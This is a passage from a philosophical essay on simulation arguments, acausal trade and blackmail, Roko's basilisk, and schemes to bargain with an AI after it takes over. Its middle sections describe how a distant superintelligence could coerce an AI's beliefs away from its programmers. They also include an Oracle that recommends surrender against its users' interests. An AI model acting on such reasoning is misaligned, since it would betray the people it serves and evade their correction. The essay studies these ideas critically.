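Bostrom's simulation argument is about frequencies, so it avoids much of this dispute. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he estimates that simulating all of human history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate that history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. The simulators could reduce the computation needed by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked.

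Let f₁ be the share of civilizations at our level that survive to reach this stage, f₂ the share of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. The share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f₁f₂N/(f₁f₂N + 1).

If one civilization in a hundred reaches the necessary stage, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, the simulated share is 100/101, or about 0.99. Since N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none of those that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. The formula matches the one for weighting, with f₁f₂ in place of r. But the simulated and unsimulated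 people exist in the same world, so the calculation doesn't require comparing worlds by their populations.

Bostrom still needs to get from the share of people who are simulated to the probability that you are one of them. His "bland indifference principle" is that people with no information about whether they belong to a group should set their credence equal to that group's share of the population. If 30 per cent of people carried a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects, you should be 30 per cent confident that you carried it. Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that anyone who has particular information about whether they belong to a group should rely on that rather than on the general proportion. The podcaster Joe Rogan raised a different objection, that we might live too early for the simulations to exist. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom replies that nobody, simulated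 or not, can tell which generation they are in, so if everyone guessed that they were early, almost everyone would be wrong.

This reasoning applies to Alexander's wager if the multiverse exists, because the originals and the copies are then all real. Someone who gives the multiverse a probability of 0.5 could reach almost 0.5 for being a copy without weighting worlds. But the share of people who are copies has no clear meaning when there are infinitely many people. Bostrom proposes taking the fraction within a sphere around the computer that ultimately runs our simulation, and finding its limit as the sphere grows. No such sphere reaches another universe, so the wager needs another measure, such as one that gives more weight to people who can be described more briefly.

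### Whether the argument undercuts its own evidence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that simulation arguments undermine the evidence they start from. Our evidence that advanced civilizations could run huge numbers of simulations comes from what physicists and computer scientists have observed. If we are simulated, they observed a simulated world, which may not resemble the one that contains the computers.

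Bostrom answers that one of his three alternatives holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are, simulations are obviously possible. If we are not, our evidence is reliable and his argument works. Carlsmith objects that the second case can't add anything to the probability that we are simulated, because none of us is simulated in it. That seems right. Bostrom's answer may protect his list of three alternatives, but it doesn't supply the probability of being a copy that the wager needs.

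Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. You wake as a human in a white room and read a sign saying that Bob created nine simulated people and one real one, that the simulated ones are all squids, and that their signs give them false information about which animals are simulated. If you believe the whole sign, you should conclude that you are the real one, since you are human. If you believe none of it, you have no reason to think that Bob simulated anyone. You can conclude that you are probably simulated only if you believe the part about the nine simulations and reject the part about the squids. Simulation arguments require the same selective scepticism, because the simulated people in our ordinary picture of the future differ from us in some detail, even if only in the books on their shelves.

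Carlsmith thinks the argument works better as a comparison between whole stories. Before you look at any evidence, a world where humans simulate nine planets of squids seems no more likely than one where some other animal simulates nine planets of humans, who wrongly expect to simulate squids. Any of the nine simulated planets could be the one with your evidence, so your chance of being on the original planet is about one in ten. He remains wary of this version too, because there is no agreed way to decide which stories are similar enough to compare, and a very strange story can dominate the calculation if it contains enough simulations.

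The distant superintelligence makes exact copies, so Dave can ignore squids and bookshelves, but he still needs a basis for r and N. Nothing anyone has observed here shows how large the computers in another universe are, and if Dave is a copy, his evidence describes only the world the simulator wanted him to see. His values of 0.001 and 1,000,000 are guesses, and under the weighting rule the guess about N can outweigh everything else.

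### The version aimed at machines

A person can ignore this reasoning, but an AI that acts on its calculated probabilities might not. Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 that people could use this to restrain a rogue AI. In his example, the AI's only goal is to do a calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing machinery. Nelson wanted the AI to assign some probability to being in a simulation run by a friendly AI to deter this behaviour. If that probability were high enough, and the AI could get its calculation done by sparing humanity, it might spare us even if it was not in a simulation.

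Nelson called this a possible last line of defence and acknowledged many ways it could fail. For example, the rogue AI might use more and more computing power to find out whether its universe would run out of it. The simulators would then have to supply the power, fake the results or deter the AI from trying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the same method as a threat to human control of AI. His Arbital article *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* considers an AI designed to find out what its programmers want and do it. The AI's goals concern the causes of its input, such as the people typing to it. A distant superintelligence could run so many copies of the AI that the most likely cause of the typing would be the superintelligence itself. The AI might then serve the superintelligence while still following its design.

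Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its observations as a part of the world that could be in various places, including inside a simulation.
2. It thinks that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in our part of the universe, and that they use a *logical decision theory*, which means choosing as if one's decision also fixes what accurate models of oneself will do.
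3. Its goals depend on its beliefs about its environment in a way that somebody could exploit by changing those beliefs.

The second condition is needed because the superintelligence never interacts with the AI directly. The damage comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, which has a reason to run the copies only if it thinks that its choice affects what the model predicts. Running them would take few resources compared with what it could gain, which is control over everything the AI could eventually reach. As a precaution, Yudkowsky would prefer to build early AIs that don't think about distant superintelligences at all. He admits in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* that a capable AI would naturally consider them, for instance when it asked why we have seen no aliens.

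The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described the attack himself, replied that trying to stop sophisticated AI from considering such ideas seemed futile. He was more optimistic about ordinary learning. If an AI makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it is in a simulation, people can correct them and limit the damage, as long as a few mistakes can't be catastrophic. An AI that is 99.999 per cent sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes, but Christiano regards that as a failure to learn. After wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation, the AI should notice the pattern.

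Yudkowsky answered that the AI might be right about being a copy. If the superintelligence really runs a million copies, almost every AI that believes it is a copy is right, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't remove this one. Simulating an early AI takes little compute, so a superintelligence that couldn't fool the AI with an empty threat would have reason to run the copies.

How much the AI can learn from its failures depends on when the simulator interferes. Suppose the AI starts at odds of 99,999 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and that a simulator would do something noticeable half the time. Each uneventful result halves the odds, so 17 of them bring the AI below even odds. But if the simulator waits for one decisive moment, every result before then is uneventful and leaves the odds unchanged. Christiano's learner could still do well on Earth by making a habit of ignoring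 simulations. That habit would mislead the copies, but the programmers want the AI on Earth to get things right, and they may reasonably care more about its mistakes than about a copy's.

### Weighting probabilities by the stakes

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) turns that preference into a general rule for making choices. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle, which honestly predicts what people will observe after each decision they might make. When hostile aliens demand territory, people ask the Oracle whether, in ten years, their President will approve of having gone to war or of having given in.

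By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because a short one containing only itself takes very little compute. It decides that the likeliest simulators have values closer to the aliens' and will show it a satisfied President if it recommends giving in. It does so, and real people lose their land. A farmer complains that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it thinks he probably doesn't, since its simulation would contain only itself.

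The farmer and the Oracle have different probabilities of being simulated because simulators have more reason to copy Oracles than farmers. Matolcsi thinks the more serious mistake was to ask for probabilities. A decision in the original world may determine what happens to a large part of the universe, but a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects only what the simulators have set aside for it. He therefore multiplies the probability of each situation by how much the decision matters there.

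Suppose the Oracle gives itself a 0.001 chance of being the original. In the original world, the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.3. In the simulations, the President always approves of giving in and never of war. The Oracle's predictions are:

- War: (0.001 × 0.9) + (0.999 × 0) = 0.0009
- Giving in: (0.001 × 0.3) + (0.999 × 1) = 0.9993

Now suppose a good outcome is worth a million units in the original world and one unit in a simulation. The expected values are:

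- War: 0.001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900
- Giving in: (0.001 × 0.3 × 1,000,000) + (0.999 × 1), or about 301

War is now about three times better, although the Oracle is as sure as before that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi applies the same rule to himself. While writing, he thought it quite likely that he was in a brief simulation that would end when he finished, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because money is worthless to someone whose world is about to end. He makes bets and other decisions almost entirely as if he lived in the original world.

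Weighting by stakes works for people who care about the world at large, because the original has far more influence over it than a copy has. It doesn't help the selfish Dave. He has 50 years to lose if he is the original and 1,000 years of torture to fear if he is a copy, so the weighting strengthens the threat. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for selfish people, and he suspects that caring about "this me" and not about one's copies is incoherent. He thinks one can coherently care about others according to how similar they are to oneself. But if Dave did that, he would care about a million copies almost as much as about himself, and the AI could threaten all of them.

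A large enough reward can also persuade an unselfish agent to give in. In the Oracle's case, war is the better choice only while a good outcome in the original world is worth more than about 1,665 times as much as one in a simulation. If a simulator offered its copies a reward worth a thousandth of what was at stake in the original world, giving in would become the better choice. Matolcsi recognises that a simulator in a huge universe might give rewards on this scale. He replies that decisions made by the original inhabitants of the huge universe would then matter even more. This reply works only if some of those inhabitants have the same evidence as we do, so that we might be among them. If their universe looks different from ours, we know we are not among them, and their larger stakes give us no reason to refuse the reward.

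## Why a simulator would reward or punish, and what refusing does

A simulator that bribes an Oracle has to spend resources on the simulation and the bribe, so it needs to get something back. What it gets depends on how the Oracle would respond, which gives the Oracle some influence over whether anyone makes the offer.

### What the simulator gains

Let k be the cost of simulating a target, including any reward or punishment, G the simulator's gain if the target complies, and y the probability of compliance. The scheme is worthwhile for the simulator only when

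yG > k.

Suppose a superintelligence values the act it wants from you at G = 1,000 units and gives up k = 1 unit to simulate and punish a copy of you. It gains overall if y, the share of targets who give in, is more than one in a thousand. A mind that controls a galaxy may find k trivial, so a slim chance of compliance could be enough. But if it knows that the target will never comply, its expected gain, yG, is zero however large G is. y should count only the compliance that the scheme produces. If 60 per cent of people would be kind to beggars anyway, and 61 per cent would be with an afterlife at stake, y is 0.01.

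This changes the meaning of p in the inequality (p − q)V > c. Pascal could treat p as fixed, since God's existence doesn't depend on who would bet on it. Here, part of p comes from simulators that act only because they expect people to respond, so p may be smaller for someone who would never respond than for someone who would.

Refusing protects people only if the simulator knows who refuses. Suppose it can't tell people apart but knows that one in a hundred gives in. If it expects to gain an average of 10 units per person simulated and use up 1, it simulates everybody and punishes the 99 in every hundred who refuse. One more person refusing hardly changes the average, so it doesn't deter the simulator.

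A simulator that ignorant is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario, though, because it could run a copy good enough to be mistaken for you and see what you would do. Once the copy has refused, your refusal is settled too, so punishing the copy gains the simulator nothing. Neither does rewarding the copy after it has complied. A simulator that punishes or rewards anyway must have bound itself beforehand, or must use a decision theory that tells it to follow through.

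### Three ways of choosing

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to leave the first box behind, and nothing otherwise. *Causal decision theory* has the slogan "Choose the action with the best causal effect", in the words of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so a causal decision theorist takes both. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability r, the expected winnings are:

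- One box: r × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when r is above 0.5005. The AI researcher Nate Soares gives the same threshold in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, but he insists that the prediction must depend on the choice. His character Omicron fills both boxes whatever people choose, so everyone should take both. Similarly, a simulator that treats its copies the same whatever they do gives nobody a reason to comply.

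Alexander used counterfactual mugging to argue that strong superintelligences would share with weak ones. Causal and evidential reasoners agree on what to do in this problem. In the original version, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfect predictor called Omega flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would have paid on tails. You learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

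- A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying costs $100 and can't change the coin.
- An evidential decision theorist also refuses. Paying would be evidence that Omega would have paid on heads, but the coin didn't land heads.
- An agent with an *updateless policy*, a rule of choice judged by how well it does across all situations, pays. The policy is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950 before the toss, and refusing is worth nothing.

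LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts. They differ on whether the heads outcome should still count once the agent knows that it didn't happen. Nesov ruled out the easy ways to avoid the question. You couldn't have signed a contract in advance, because you hadn't heard of the game, and he stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel worlds, so hardly any other version of you collects the money.

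Paying for a prize that you know you can't win can be a good policy even when no predictor is involved. In a game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it. Suppose she then loses p² dollars, where p is her opponent's confidence that the card is high. If she draws a low card, she can lose nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar half the time. If she never shows a card, p stays at one-half and she loses only 25 cents each time. Hiding a low card costs Alice 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high one.

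A causal decision theorist who would normally refuse Omega may still have reason to pay if Omega makes its predictions by simulation. Omega might run a copy of you and show the copy tails. If you might be that copy, your payment could cause the original to receive $10,000. With an even chance of being the copy, and equal concern for the original, paying is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100), the same $4,950. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether causal decision theory can recommend the best advance policy if the agent adjusts its beliefs about which copy it is. A selfish copy doesn't care about the original's money, but Armstrong's boxed AI threatens to torture the copy itself. Causal decision theory can therefore give Dave a reason to open the box if he thinks he is likely enough to be a copy.

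Copies can also make a losing policy look attractive. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers $100 on heads, and runs two copies of you on heads. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But an agent who weights worlds by their number of observers assigns a two-thirds chance to being a copy. If the agent also assumes that all copies choose alike, paying seems worth (2/3 × $100) − (1/3 × $101) = $33. Omega can make even worse bargains look good to this agent by running more copies.

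### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a threat that a future AI might make against people alive now. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs the argument from two of Yudkowsky's ideas. The first, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that would pursue what humanity would want after further moral progress. The second, timeless decision theory, lets agents cooperate by accounting for the correlation between their decisions.

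Suppose Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code, and that Bob's code rewards her if she left him money and harms her if she didn't. Alice can see this, so Bob's threat affects her before he exists. Roko put a benevolent AI in Bob's place. The AI could prevent disasters, so it would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. It would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they might model it well enough to be influenced by its threat.

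Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Later accounts often reversed this and presented the argument as an appeal for donations. When a commenter said that threats of torture would make people storm the institute working on the AI, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob with pitchforks.

Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. In his reply, which the journal article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* dates to 24 July, he wrote that thinking in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail people was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out their threats. The ban attracted attention, and websites such as RationalWiki spread the belief that LessWrong's members had accepted the argument. According to the Alignment Forum article, most had rejected it, and outside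 accounts offered no evidence of widespread belief except the ban.

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had been shocked that Roko would publicly post an idea he believed would get its readers tortured. Yudkowsky also feared that some unknown variant might work, and saw no benefit to readers in exposing them to it.

The first objection to the basilisk is that the AI has nothing to gain from torture. By the time it exists, everyone has already donated or not, so punishing them would use up k without changing what they did. This objection relies on causal reasoning. Yudkowsky, who thought rational agents could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, pointed out that anyone who holds that view already doubts that causal reasoning is always correct.

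Yudkowsky's second objection doesn't depend on that dispute. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out. It has a reason to follow through only if its victims can tell a real threat from a bluff, which requires detailed knowledge of a mind that nobody has built. Yudkowsky thought that no one on Earth, including himself, could make themselves vulnerable to this blackmail even if they tried. This seems to me the decisive objection to Roko's original argument, and it is even stronger against threats from a superintelligence in another universe.

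A Pascalian can still say that the chance of a real threat is tiny but not zero, and then multiply that chance by an enormous amount of torture. Yudkowsky's third objection was that people should refuse to give in, however great the threatened harm. In 2010 he called it an "obvious equilibrium" to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail.

### Telling a trade from a threat

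An *acausal threat* influences its target only because the target predicts that it would be made. Yudkowsky's rule requires some way to distinguish such threats from trades. A natural test is whether the target ends up better off than it would have been without the offer, which makes the offer a trade, or worse off, which makes it a threat.

Suppose a simulator gives an afterlife only to people who are kind to beggars. The same policy can be a trade or a threat, depending on what would have happened otherwise. If death would have been the end, the policy offers a trade, and refusing it forgoes a benefit. If a pact like Alexander's would have given everyone an afterlife, the policy threatens to withhold it from the unkind.

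The test is even harder to apply to copies. A simulator might give a copy five pleasant minutes and then switch it off for refusing. This may be a small favour to a copy that would otherwise never have existed, but it kills one that would otherwise have had a long simulated life. Someone who follows the rule has to decide which comparison is right, and a simulator that wants its demand to count as a trade will choose the one that suits it.

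### Refusing every threat

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that if an agent may face blackmail, its designer does better to build it to refuse. Suppose a blackmailer demands 100 units and threatens to inflict a loss of 150. An agent already facing the threat would save 50 by paying. But if the blackmailer can tell which agents would pay and threatens only those, agents that would pay lose 100 and agents that would refuse lose nothing.

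The result depends on how well the blackmailer reads people. If it mistakes a payer for a refuser, or a refuser for a payer, with probability e, the expected losses are:

- A policy of paying: 100 × (1 − e)
- A policy of refusing: 150 × e

Refusing is better when e is below 0.4, but if the threatened loss is a million times larger, e must be below about one in 1.5 million. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore can't commit to refusing every threat if the harm has no upper limit, unless it is confident that the other side reads it almost perfectly. A simulator that runs exact copies of the agent might read it that accurately, unlike a stranger who asks for five dollars.

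Yudkowsky has proposed a more flexible kind of refusal. Suppose he and another player are dividing $10, and the other player demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more. To discourage the demand, Yudkowsky accepts an expected share of about $3.33 instead of the $4 he would get by always agreeing. If the fair payment to a blackmailer is zero, the same reasoning leads to never paying, but people have to agree on what is fair, which again depends on the comparison.

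He argues that the other player can't escape this by committing first, because commitment races occur only between agents who would act like idiots when faced with a committed opponent. That may be true of ideal agents who know each other's reasoning. But a simulator that commits to punishing refusers before examining its targets could still gain if enough of them give in, and it will punish the rest because it has committed to doing so. A simulator that enjoys punishing refusers doesn't need anyone to give in. Refusing doesn't deter either kind of simulator, so the refuser is punished anyway.

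*Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if an earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but few people have planned their response to a superintelligence in another universe. They can still adopt the policy they would have chosen in advance, but this can influence a simulator only if it predicts that they will.

Yudkowsky's precaution of building AIs that don't think about distant superintelligences would also keep threats from reaching those AIs. Arbital's example is an AI that concludes a simulated paperclip maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI secretly rewrites its goals to favour paperclips. A person who has heard the argument can't forget it at will, but vaguely worrying about a superintelligence is very far from modelling one.

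Nobody has proved that refusal works. According to the Alignment Forum article, no one has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium, but no one has shown that agents following logical decision theories give in to blackmail either. Academic philosophers have been sceptical of the wider programme. *On Functional Decision Theory* is a referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares about a leading logical decision theory. The referee, who thought the account was wrong, recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper.

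### Bargaining with an AI that takes over

In 2024 Soares and Matolcsi debated a scheme in which humans are the simulators. Nelson had proposed the idea in 2007, and Matolcsi developed it in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Suppose humanity someday builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles much of the universe. The superintelligence could simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and leaves the people there alive and free, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it harms the people, it gets at most a server to run on.

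An AI that has really taken over the Earth can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains 10 if the world is simulated. If s is the probability it assigns to being simulated, it should spare humanity when 10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11. The simulators can also offer more planets to an AI that thinks simulation is less likely.

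An AI's main loss from sparing people may be time, because it could expand faster by turning the Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year about one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes permanently unreachable. Allowing for competition from aliens, he estimates that the AI would lose at most one hundred-millionth of its resources by waiting a year. He thinks enough people would give up a share several times that size to save their friends and families.

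Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough resources for it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, quantum events split reality into branches with different weights. Humanity's outcome may be almost the same in all of them, even if we don't know which outcome it is, so 20 per cent confidence in success doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches. If a doomed world would have succeeded only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone the right way, the successful branches have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, about one part in 4 × 10²². Their inhabitants couldn't buy even one star for the people in the doomed branches with everything they owned.

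Matolcsi replied that the civilizations offering the reward could be in branches that separated from ours much earlier, as long as they resembled ours. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, added that a small quantum event about 35 years ago could have led to a different person being born in Soares's place. If Soares's work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by even one in 10 billion, then quantum events can change that chance by at least as much, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares accepted that going back decades made a large difference, and said his figure was meant for people who were already about to die.

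Greenblatt's figure is high enough to rule out 2⁻⁷⁵ but doesn't make the deal feasible. Branches with one ten-billionth of the weight could offer at most one ten-billionth of the total resources, a hundredth of what an AI might lose from Matolcsi's year of delay. They could offer planets to an AI that didn't mind waiting, but branches making the offer would need to be far more common to compensate an AI that did.

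Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to simulate. He withdrew this objection after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet. Simulators could look for real civilizations in their own territory that were about to launch a dangerous AI, and base their simulations on those. But Soares thought this showed the simulation was unnecessary. Aliens could openly buy the creators from an AI, instead of hiding and later paying it two stars for having given its creators one. He expected a future in which aliens buy copies of us to be "weird rather than nice", since the buyers might want us for many purposes.

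Lucius Bushnaq raised a different problem in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. An AI that wins can also run simulations in which AIs that ignore humanity do well. If humans win with probability p and sparing them takes c resources, he estimated that the humans would have to commit about c/p to prevail, or 1,000c if p is 0.001. Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to reward the AIs in its simulations, and that an AI that valued every planet equally had no reason to outbid people willing to give up 10 planets for the Earth.

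Humans face the same difficulty as Roko's AI, because once they have survived, giving planets to simulated AIs can't cause their survival. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, asked why people in the distant future would honour a promise that amounts to their ancestors shouting at them. Matolcsi compared it to a child's solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of an adult fortune on action figures, which he thought the adult would probably keep. Dai thought that the share might matter much more to people who could turn every planet into something they valued. He also wrote that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, although he knew of no better specific theory.

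The two sides disagreed about whether the scheme was a threat. An AI that wants paperclips in the real universe should welcome the simulations, because they give it a chance at 10 more planets. Soares argued that an AI concerned with the experiences of its own instances would see the scheme as a threat and ignore it, because the simulators would be creating instances that suffer if those instances refuse. Matolcsi tried to design the payoffs so that no AI would regret having been simulated. For an AI that mainly wants to survive, he suggested guaranteed survival if it hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, a 50 per cent chance if it merely spares people, and at most 25 per cent if it harms them. Whether a 25 per cent chance is a gift or a punishment depends on whether it is compared with never having been created or with being left alone.

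Later posts have taken up parts of the proposal. *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*, from May 2025, links to it. Randomizing could help with Soares's worry that similar civilizations all fail together, because some would try different approaches. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, from February 2026, is about AIs that pursue reward, which need not reason like Matolcsi's paperclip maximizer.

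Matolcsi accepted that his argument suggests we are probably in a simulation too. An AI that reads his proposal has a fairly clear idea of what its simulators would want, but he could find no such instructions for people. If we are in the kind of simulation he described, the simulators are testing the AI and may not expect anything from us. His only guess was that they would reward ordinary morality, perhaps with extra kindness to young AIs.

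## Hypotheses that no observation can test

Anyone who considers the wager has to guess what simulators want from people, as Matolcsi did, because no observation could reveal it.

### Why experience leaves the odds alone

The *likelihood ratio* is the number by which Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds. It was four for the dark clouds in the umbrella example.

Suppose someone gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that they live in an ordinary universe rather than a simulation that reproduces it in every detail and whose operator has not yet intervened. They then see a fair coin land heads ten times in a row. This has a probability of 1/1,024 in the ordinary universe and the same probability in the simulation, because its coins are equally fair. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. The same is true of any later observation, however surprising, so a lifetime of observations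 would leave the odds unchanged.

Years without any sign of a simulator are evidence only against a simulator that might have shown itself by now. The same is true for the AI that Christiano hoped would learn from its failed predictions. Alexander's superentity acts only after death, so those years are not evidence against it.

Experience also gives no evidence about what a simulator wants. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that a simulator would reward kindness to beggars rather than punish it. Life on Earth is the same either way, so the odds are still 2 to 1 when a beggar asks for money.

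### What it costs to fit the evidence

Carl Sagan's parable of the dragon, which *Belief in Belief* retells, shows how a claim can become untestable. A man says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They could still listen for its breathing, look for footprints or measure the oxygen it uses. But when they offer to listen, he says it is inaudible too.

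Retreats like this make a hypothesis less probable to begin with. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues this for the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat and scientists are feeding you false experiences through a computer. Stated that broadly, the hypothesis predicts almost nothing. The scientists might want to produce pleasure, comedy or the sensation of purple, and their equipment might stall or have bugs, so a bland, continuous life in the early twenty-first century is one possibility among a great many. One can stipulate that the scientists want to simulate exactly that life and never make mistakes, but the extra stipulation lowers the hypothesis's prior probability.

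Suppose the vat has a prior probability of 0.01, and one group of scientists in a thousand would give you a life like yours.

| Version of the hypothesis | Prior | Probability of your experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists with unspecified aims | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Scientists who simulate a life like yours | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The product of prior probability and likelihood is the same, so there is "no free lunch", as Huemer put it on Econlib. The hypothesis of an ordinary universe does better because lasting objects that obey laws would explain why experience is coherent.

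Huemer's argument is good against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis but weaker against the wager. The scientists running the vat have no particular reason to imitate an ordinary life. A superintelligence that wants to influence people on Earth does, because its copies must have the same experiences as the originals. It may be unlikely to have that aim, though, since it could do many other things with its computers. This may reduce p a great deal, but only by a finite factor, which a larger V can offset.

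### Calling the hypothesis meaningless

The logical positivists, a philosophical movement of the 1920s and 1930s, would have rejected the argument at an earlier step. They held that a factual statement has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. On that view, "we live in a simulation that no one can detect" is neither true nor false, so it can't be assigned a probability.

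The positivist objection doesn't refute the usual wager, because a copy that wakes up in an afterlife has excellent evidence of a simulator, though too late to help with the choice. It applies better to versions in which the simulator harms strangers in another universe and nobody here ever finds out.

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky argued against dismissing even hypotheses that no observation can test. Suppose you send a photon, a particle of light, into the emptiness between superclusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually pass a point after which it can never affect you. Even aliens who caught it couldn't tell you. If unobservable things don't exist, the photon has to vanish at that point, which would violate the conservation of energy and require a new law of physics about what you can observe.

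That the photon continues to exist follows from equations that people have tested in other ways, so Yudkowsky calls it an *implied* invisible. Someone who thinks a monster ate the photon believes in an *additional* invisible, an event that no tested law implies. Yudkowsky would leave additional invisibles at their prior probability and otherwise ignore them. The distinction could matter to a real decision. If people send a ship to found a colony so far away that no message can ever return, they still have reason to care whether the colonists will be happy.

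Some premises of the wager might be implied invisibles. If a well-tested cosmology implied a universe large enough to contain every possible arrangement of matter, it would also imply that some of them are superintelligences with enormous computers. Tegmark's multiverse has weaker support, since no experiment has tested the claim that every consistent mathematical structure exists. If it does exist, it contains simulators that reward kindness to beggars and others that punish it, and no physical law gives the first group more weight.

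Alexander tries to supply that missing step with bargaining theory. If he succeeded, the superentity's wishes would be an implied invisible too, but his derivation assumes that there is a single pact and that its values are the moral law, and nobody has tested either assumption. Physics might one day help us estimate s, the probability that simulators exist and can reach us. But which way to bet depends on a − b, the chance that such a simulator rewards the act minus the chance that it punishes it, and physics offers no help with that.

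Yudkowsky admitted that his principle can fail in theory. In his example, invisible demons might torture 3^^^3 people, somewhere you can never check, if you say the word "Niblick". The demons are additional invisible entities, but the product of their prior probability and the number of victims could still be huge. He couldn't think of a case where the principle fails in human practice. The simulator wager has exactly the same form as his exception, so the principle doesn't justify dismissing it without a further argument about the probabilities.

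### Zero, infinitesimal, vague and missing probabilities

A person who accepts that the hypothesis is meaningful can still give it a probability of zero. This ends the wager, because zero times any V is zero. The usual objection is *regularity*, the principle that a rational person gives zero probability only to impossibilities. Hájek and Jackson mention a counterexample: the probability that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, although it could happen. But that probability is zero because it is spread over a continuum of instants, and nothing comparable requires giving zero to the simulator hypothesis. Evidence also can't raise a probability of zero. Even if a voice from the sky announced the simulation and proved it by rearranging the stars, applying Bayes' theorem would mean multiplying zero odds by an enormous likelihood ratio, which still gives zero.

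An *infinitesimal* probability is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Its effect on Pascal's own wager is unclear, because an infinitesimal times an infinite reward can be large or small, depending on the sizes of both. But it defeats the newer wagers, because their payoff V is finite. An infinitesimal p therefore makes pV infinitesimal too, and so smaller than any ordinary loss from accepting the wager.

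Such a tiny probability is hard to justify. Hájek and Jackson report the suggestion that an infinite range of possible deities could be a reason to give Pascal's God an infinitesimal probability. There may be infinitely many possible simulators too, but an infinite list doesn't require infinitesimals, since the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all ordinary positive numbers and add up to one. Assigning an infinitesimal is also nearly as dogmatic as assigning zero, because no finite likelihood ratio can raise it even to one in a trillion.

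Most people couldn't give an exact probability that their neighbour has a can of tuna. Hájek and Jackson use this example to motivate *imprecise* probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Hájek has argued that Pascal's wager fails if a rational person may use a range that includes zero, and defenders of regularity reply that the range must exclude zero. Even then, imprecision can weaken the newer wagers, because which way to bet depends on whether a difference is positive or negative, and imprecise probabilities may not settle that.

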